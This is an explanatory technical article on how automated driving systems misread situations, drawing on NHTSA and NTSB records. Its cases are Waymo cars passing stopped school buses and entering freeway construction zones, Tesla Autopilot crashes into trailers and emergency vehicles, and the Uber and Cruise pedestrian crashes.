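Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a hinged stop sign on the driver's side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation of the problem, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the road past its entire left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA had learned of the event from a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

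Waymo gave NHTSA its explanation on 10 December, when it recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

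These features predated the trouble, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and cars waiting at school buses began to classify themselves as blocking someone.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car moves out of the way whenever its software estimates more than a 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. At a typical school bus stop, the old prediction method estimates a 20% chance and the new method estimates 60%. The car now drives off, although neither the rule nor the bus's appearance has changed.

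The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault also took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and did not name the city. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing buses and found the cause. Waymo then released a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and of 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

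### What is the bus waiting for?

A bus waiting for children and a bus waiting for a car to move can be stopped in the same position. They differ in the driver's intention, which no sensor measures directly. Software has to infer it from behaviour and context, and two intentions can produce the same behaviour. More accurate lidar would not help much with this kind of aliasing, since the car may already measure the position of the bus to within a few centimetres.

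At a school bus stop, however, the ambiguity should have been harmless. While the stop arm is out, the car must stay put, even if it is in the way. Both intentions therefore call for the same action, so this is not aliasing under Chrisman's definition. The cars in the recall had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus, so their software had evidently detected that they had to stop. It then prioritized moving out of the way over staying put, which is a decision fault. Waymo's remedy fits this diagnosis because it reverses that priority.

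The failure could be blamed on the prediction instead. Wang and colleagues' rule assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and the false conclusion about blocking the bus came before the decision to move. The lights and the stop arm were evidence that the bus was waiting for children. If the prediction software did not use them, it lost a difference that the sensors had recorded, which is model-level aliasing. Waymo did not tell NHTSA which cues the prediction used. Even so, the priority was the right thing to fix first, because predictions of intent will sometimes be wrong and a car that stays stopped until the stop arm folds away doesn't depend on them.

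The Atlanta car may also have had a sensor problem. It approached from the right, and the stop arm was on the left, so the bus could have hidden the arm. That might help explain why the car set off, but not why it continued along the left side, where the arm was extended.

### The wrong answer in Austin

By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymos illegally passing its buses. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had "meaningfully improved" performance.

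On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after every car had the update, another Waymo passed a bus in Austin during the morning pick-up. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, published its preliminary findings in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

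1. A bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with five lanes, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
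5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB's published summary gives the order of events but does not say that the passing cars caused the question.

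If the software did treat the other cars as evidence, it faced a second problem of inferring intent. Drivers may pass a bus because its signals are off or because they are breaking the law. Suppose the Waymo initially assigns a 99% probability to the signals being on, and that drivers pass 95% of buses with their signals off and 5% of those with their signals on. Each passing car then multiplies the odds that the signals are off by 19. Four independent passes would multiply those odds by about 130,000, taking them from 99 to 1 against to about 1,300 to 1 in favour.

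But the four passes were probably not independent. Drivers copy one another, and on such a wide road several may have made the same mistake about the law. If the four passes together are worth only one independent pass, the chance that the signals are on is still 84%, and the car should wait. (These figures are invented.)

Sensor-level aliasing is unlikely here because the weather was clear, it was daylight, and the Waymo had stopped before any other vehicle. Its question shows that the software was uncertain whether the signals were active, possibly because it had lost track of them (model-level aliasing). Stopping and asking was sensible, but a single "No" should not have been enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. If the software still had evidence of active signals at that moment, accepting the answer was a decision fault by the system as well as a mistake by the agent.

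The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so a still image could catch it unlit, although the stop arms would still be out. The investigation also covers the other incidents in Austin, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

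Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the Waymo's software classified the car as blocking anyone. The November update may have completely fixed the fault in the recall without changing how the car behaved on East Oltorf Street.

### The recall query of November 2026

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another incident on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding.

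On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will also try to determine what caused those later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

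Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, while the period since then includes most of a school year. If 20 incidents had occurred in those nine weeks and 21 in the next 35 school weeks, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters. The fleet's mileage may also have changed. Any incident after the update shows that cars could still pass a stopped bus, but proper before-and-after testing is needed to determine whether the remedy worked.

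Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### Recall 26E035

The freeway recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and its production dates run from March 2022 to May 2026. The school bus recall covered a much shorter period, applying to software from 20 August to 5 November 2025. This suggests that a new release introduced the school bus fault, while the freeway fault had been in the system for years, perhaps without appearing until the cars had encountered enough closures.

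These are the main freeway events of 2026, including two in November that led California to act:

| Date | Place | Waymos | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
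| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, less than a month after the restrictions began, the seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall.

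Waymo told NHTSA that its cars may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because they wrongly prioritize avoiding another freeway hazard, because they don't recognize the zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause of the defect blank, as it did in the flood recall.

### Failure to recognize the zone, or wrong priority

A closed lane can easily look open. On a fast road, the cones along a closure may stand 40 metres apart, and a car about 5 metres long can drive between them without touching anything. The row as a whole marks the closure, so software that stores the cones as separate obstacles could avoid every one of them and still enter the closed lane. That would be model-level aliasing, because the camera and lidar had recorded the row but the software had not represented it as a row. Waymo has not disclosed how its software represents cones.

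With the wrong priority, the software could recognize a construction zone and still steer the car into it. Imagine a car in an open lane behind a truck that is braking hard, with an apparently empty closed lane alongside. The planner gives each option a risk score and chooses the lowest. Staying in the lane and braking scores 5. Moving over scores 1, plus a penalty if the software has recognized that the lane is closed. If the penalty is 50, the car brakes. If it is only 3, moving over scores 4 and the car enters the construction zone. The car also moves over if the software hasn't recognized the zone, because there is then no penalty.

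The last two cases look identical from outside because the car drives between the cones in both, but one is a decision fault and the other is model-level aliasing. A car that hadn't noticed the closure would need both better recognition and a corrected penalty, because with the penalty still at 3 it would enter the lane even after recognizing the closure. Waymo's "and/or" leaves open which of these happened on 18 May, and may mean that the seven cars did not all fail for the same reason. Waymo could check its logs to see whether each car had marked the lane as closed before it crossed the line of cones.

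The cause is clearer in the Phoenix case. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", which suggests a perception failure. The signs were presumably visible, so model-level aliasing is the best guess, but a badly placed sign or one hidden behind a truck would make it sensor-level aliasing. Nobody outside Waymo can rule that out without the recordings.

The Phoenix closures were also planned in advance, so the cars could have used a schedule from the road authority to identify closed ramps even if they couldn't do so from their cameras. But crews may start late or close a different lane, and a schedule doesn't cover emergency work.

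Waymo's original recall filing of 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July is more specific. The updated software addresses both stated causes: it is better at recognizing freeway construction zones and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, even if the detection is uncertain. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones, the identification of planned closures, and the help available from remote assistance. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

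### California's restriction

About four months later, on 5 November, three Waymos "entered an active construction closure" on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

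The traffic break also requires the car to infer intent. The road beyond the patrol cars is empty because the officers are keeping it empty. A slow police car with its lights on might be holding traffic back, or its driver might want other vehicles to go around. Weaving across lanes is a strong clue that the police car is holding traffic back, but it takes several seconds to see. Waymo has not published a cause for this event or for the one on US 101, so the cars may have misread the situation or recognized it and acted wrongly.

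On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV acted mainly because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The traffic break also contributed to the decision.

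The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

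### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo describes the freeway events as "largely isolated incidents" and says the one on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also reports that, over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, a ban could do harm by moving passengers into cars driven by people.

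However, the comparison is a poor measure of safety near closed lanes, because they make up such a small part of all driving. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past a freeway construction zone, and Waymo's crash rate there is 100 times the average human rate. Those miles would raise Waymo's overall crash rate by only 1% of the human rate, so a 95% reduction would become 94%. Road workers would face a serious danger, and they are not the people who benefit from safer taxi rides.

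The word "isolated" fits the number of occasions better than the number of cars. Sixteen Waymos entered construction zones on the four dates in the table, all but one of them on a day when at least two others did the same. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas if one human driver misses the cones, the next may notice them. The number of intrusions therefore depends partly on how many Waymos arrive before somebody stops them.

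Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars, so people clearly do it too. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, for Waymos and for human drivers on the same streets. The bus cameras in Austin could provide some of this data.

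The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's recall filing implies at least 13 passes related to the fault: the 12 that led to citations and the first known event. Even if one in ten such passes ended in a collision, there would be about a 25% chance of no collisions in 13 passes.

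## Stopped vehicles mistaken for harmless background

Cars with driver-assistance systems have hit trucks and parked emergency vehicles at full speed. Unlike a closed freeway lane, which may contain nothing solid, these vehicles are large metal objects that a sensor can detect. Most of the cars in this section are Teslas running Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises, so the crashes also involve drivers who didn't act in time.

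### Why a truck can look like a road sign to radar

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) toward a stopped truck. Its radar measures a closing speed of 30 m/s for the truck and almost the same speed for every other stationary object ahead, including guard rails, parked cars and the sign over the lane.

Radar should be able to tell the truck from the sign by height, but older automotive radar measures height poorly. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the radar's small vertical opening angle. At a distance of 150 metres, a sign 5 metres above the road and the middle of a trailer, 2 metres above the road, are only about 1.1° apart when seen from a radar half a metre off the ground. A radar that can only separate objects at least 5° apart vertically could not distinguish them until the car was about 34 metres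 away.

The closing speeds differ slightly because the car is not heading straight at the sign. At 150 metres the difference is about 0.01 m/s, and *SAFERad* (2025) gives the speed resolution of most automotive radars as around 0.25 m/s. The difference reaches 0.25 m/s at about 35 metres, but a car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

Hills add to the problem. If the road rises by 2%, a truck 150 metres ahead stands 3 metres higher than the car, so the middle of its trailer is at the same height as a sign over a flat road. Even with a perfect height measurement, the car could not distinguish the truck from the sign without data on the shape of the road.

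At long range, a stopped truck and a sign can look the same to the sensor, which is sensor-level aliasing. Software can make the problem worse by filtering out stationary echoes, which it identifies by subtracting the car's own speed from each reading. The filter suits cruise control, which mainly follows moving traffic, but it makes a stopped truck look the same as an empty lane. This is model-level aliasing, because the raw readings for the truck and the empty lane were clearly different. The filter also discards the closer readings that could have distinguished the truck from the sign.

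According to techyes' *Tesla autopilot crash emergency vehicle probe nhtsa*, Tesla's manual warned drivers that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stopped one.

Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reprints a 2016 post in which Tesla announced a way to rely more on radar. Its cars would record the positions of stationary radar objects and note whether drivers braked for them. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would list its location as harmless. This helps with permanent signs and bridges because their locations provide evidence, missing from the radar echo, that they are harmless. A truck that stops under a listed bridge is a harder case because its echo comes from almost the same place as the bridge's.

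### A pale trailer against a bright sky

A camera can show how high a road sign is, but it needs a visible boundary to separate an object from its background. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a white trailer might measure 246 and the sky behind it 250, so random variation of a few units can hide the edge. If both are bright enough to reach 255, the image contains no difference between them, which is sensor-level aliasing. The road is also visible under a high trailer, so part of the lane looks clear.

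Tesla blamed this kind of low contrast for the first of the two fatal crashes described below. Neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*.

Another possible explanation is that the camera recorded the trailer clearly but its software ignored it, which would be model-level aliasing. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports that the software classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target.

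### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove under the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing semitrailer in much the same way in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. The main facts come from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. For Delray Beach, the speed limit comes from Green Car Reports and the timing of the driver's last actions comes from Consumer Reports.

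| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Speed limit | 65 mph | 55 mph |
| Truck's movement | Turning left across the highway | Crossing at about 11 mph |
| Driver's hands | Detected for 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot | Off the wheel for the last 8 seconds |
| Braking by car or driver | None | None |

Both trucks were moving, but a truck crossing at right angles moves neither toward the car nor away from it, so its radar speed reading is almost the same as a stopped truck's.

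The Williston car's log has no record of the system identifying the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The system had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds. It could brake for an object that the camera could not classify only if the radar also detected it. The radar was built for traffic moving in the same direction as the car. The log does not show whether the radar received an echo that the software then dismissed.

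Tesla's low-contrast explanation for the Williston crash is hard to check because investigators recovered no camera images. The sun was high and behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the camera. That fits a bright trailer against a bright sky, but a witness said glare was not a problem. NHTSA later tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m., before sunrise. A bright sky may have contributed at Williston, but the limits of the design can explain the failure without it.

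Both truck drivers failed to yield, and the NTSB included this in the probable cause of each crash, along with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. At Williston, the truck should have been visible to the car's driver for at least seven seconds. The car had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel during the trip, and six of them had escalated to a chime. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on Autopilot only ten seconds before the impact.

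NHTSA found no defect in the Williston car's system, because the car had performed as designed and none of the manufacturers the agency asked had designed automatic brakes for crossing traffic. But NTSB held that the system's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. After Delray Beach, NTSB criticized NHTSA for not developing a way to verify that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads.

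### Stopped emergency vehicles

In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas on Autopilot that had struck emergency vehicles attending earlier crashes. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, resulting in 15 injuries and one death.

Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes NHTSA's finding that collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and that automatic braking intervened in about half. In those cases the software distinguished the vehicle from harmless background, but too late. The late response is consistent with radar readings that become clear only at short range, though braking thresholds deliberately set to trigger late would produce the same record.

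NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes. In 211 of them, including the emergency-vehicle crashes, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases. In 59 of these, it was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

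These figures are strong evidence that drivers were not watching the road. But they leave out every safe stop, so they don't give an error rate for Autopilot.

Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough. The recall addressed how drivers supervise the system, not how it detects stopped vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a query into whether the remedy worked, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

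### Braking for nothing

A car that treats harmless stationary echoes as obstacles makes the opposite error and brakes when its path is clear. In one set of test drives cited in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events. According to Tesla's 2016 post, a discarded drinks can with its concave end facing the car can also look like a large obstacle to radar.

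NHTSA had 300 reports of unexpected braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y when it opened an investigation in 2022, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing the decline and the low hazard. The braking had not moved cars out of position in their lanes or brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

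Complaints are an incomplete count, since drivers may get used to the braking or not bother to report it. The decline may mean that Tesla improved its software's ability to tell real obstacles from harmless ones, or that it raised the level of certainty the software needs before braking. The second change would also make the car miss more real obstacles.

The table below shows the difference with invented numbers. A fleet encounters a million harmless stationary objects and 100 stopped trucks. The software gives each one a danger score and brakes if the score is above a threshold. The scores for harmless objects and for trucks form two overlapping bell curves, which are further apart for the sharper sensor.

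| Invented example | Trucks missed, out of 100 | False braking, per million harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Older sensor, low threshold | 16 | 22,750 |
| Older sensor, medium threshold | 50 | 1,350 |
| Older sensor, high threshold | 84 | 32 |
| Sharper sensor, high threshold | 2 | 32 |

No threshold works well with the older sensor, because moving the threshold only trades missed trucks for false alarms. The low threshold still misses 16 trucks, and because harmless objects are so much more common than stopped trucks, it causes about 270 false alarms for each truck it detects. The sharper sensor misses fewer trucks without adding any false braking.

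Tesla's 2016 plan called for full braking only at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. Under the rule used earlier for floodwater, that would make sense only if needless full braking did about 10,000 times as much harm as failing to brake fully for a real obstacle. The plan was less extreme than this ratio suggests, because milder braking would start at lower certainty and the driver was supposed to catch whatever the system missed.

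A high threshold for reacting to stationary objects can seem acceptable when the driver is expected to catch what the system misses. But the same threshold makes the ride smooth and false alarms rare, and after months of such driving, people may stop watching the road.

### Imaging radar and cameras alone

Carmakers have since taken two approaches. One is imaging radar, which measures height much more finely. With the earlier dimensions, a radar that could separate elevation angles 1° apart would distinguish the sign from the trailer at about 170 metres on a level road, instead of 34. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) describes such radar as widely available.

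In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars, including the Model Y, and relying on cameras instead. Camera images usually show that a sign hangs above the road, so this removes one source of false braking, but it did not end crashes with crossing trailers. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the fatal crash.

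Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches a camera's lens, and the sun can overwhelm the part of the image around it. Radar largely avoids these problems. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024).

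In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and lists six more incidents to examine. Tesla's responses had revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting.

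On 2 July, the day it closed the false-braking case, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes caused the system to miss more. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due by 12 August, but it is unclear what Tesla supplied. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by 试驾备忘录 (2026), the investigation appeared to be still open on 5 December.

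### Can a system tell that its view is poor?

When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation is mainly about this software. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the loss of visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

A lens covered in mud is easy to detect because the image stops changing as the car moves. Fog is harder, because an empty road in light fog and a road where fog hides a stopped car can produce the same image. The software only needs to detect that the camera can't rule out a stopped car at a given distance, not determine whether one is there. For example, it could check how far away it can still find lane markings, although worn markings would give the same result as fog.

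Another clue is a vehicle that disappears from the software's description. If the car was following a van two seconds ago and the van did not turn off or change lanes, it is almost certainly still there. Software that treats the lane as empty has lost its record of the van, which is model-level aliasing. This clue does not help with a vehicle that the cameras never detected.

The detector of poor visibility also needs a threshold that alerts drivers when they need to take over, but not so often that they ignore the warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked what testing supported the change. Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

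Tesla has also introduced what it calls a direct photon count, which uses the camera's raw light readings. This could help with glare if ordinary image processing was discarding useful detail, but it can't reveal a car if the dust kept all of its light from reaching the camera.

### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that using several kinds of sensor is more dangerous than relying on one, because contradictory readings create ambiguity. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it after judging that radar added more noise than useful signal. The record of false braking gives Musk's argument some support. Overhead signs confused radar, and complaints fell sharply while Tesla was relying on cameras. The Williston car hit the truck even though it had both radar and a camera.

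The argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Tesla's 2016 post said radar passes easily through fog, dust, rain and snow. Fog and dust both feature in NHTSA's investigation. According to 快科技, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk privately conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone. He objected at the time that no radar was good enough. Many Chinese carmakers now include lidar as a backup, and it has become cheap enough for cars costing around 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

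The nine crashes do not prove that radar would have helped. NHTSA has not published a finding that radar would have prevented any of them, and there is no crash rate for similar cars with radar to compare against. Owners' accounts of successful drives in fog are no better as evidence in Tesla's favor, because they leave out the drives that went badly.

Sensors can conflict, as Musk says, and the harm depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90% of stopped trucks and each raise a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, with independent errors. If the software brakes only when both report a truck, it detects 81% of the trucks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If it brakes when either reports one, it detects 99%, but its false-alarm rate rises to about 2%. The Williston car used the first rule for objects it could not classify.

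Better software would weight each sensor according to the conditions. In thick fog, a camera image of an empty road is weak evidence that the road is empty, so a radar echo should count for more. A conflict between the two can also be a sign that the camera's view is poor. In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best possible decision worse, because the software could always ignore it. Removing the radar avoids the conflict but leaves the car with less evidence about what is behind the fog.

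A direct test would compare the same cars with and without radar in fog, glare and dust. Tesla may already have some of this data, since it sold both kinds of car. NHTSA has asked for any tests of performance in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change.

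## Two crashes in which the car misread a pedestrian

An extra sensor helps only if the software keeps and uses the sensor's data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, more than five seconds after first detecting her. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco 38 seconds after first detecting her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

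### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph on North Mill Avenue, which was dry and had street lighting. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing the road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing description of her:

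| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
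| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its *tracking history*, the record of where the object had been. The label supplied a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

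The software never predicted that the woman would cross the road. Whenever its label for her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

The NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she walked about 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or a little over 5 feet per second. A straight line through two of her positions one second apart led into the car's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, lidar had been detecting her for more than a second. The car was then 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within its normal braking limits.

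This is model-level aliasing. The harmless look-alike was a cyclist riding along the next lane. A bicycle crossing the road appears side-on, but a single lidar scan might still leave some doubt between the two. A series of positions removes almost all of that doubt. The sensors supplied such a series, but the software stopped using the earlier positions each time it changed the object's label, so it could not build up a belief over time.

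Even the right label might not have been enough. According to NTSB's separate *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from her movement, and only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

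The software then failed in deciding how to respond. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking, which is also why designers filter out stationary radar echoes. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognized the emergency could have cut the impact speed to roughly 25 mph, assuming that the brakes responded quickly.

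The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

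### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The most detailed account of the second crash is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the public version of the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

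Cruise's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car sent its first braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an object it could not identify, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

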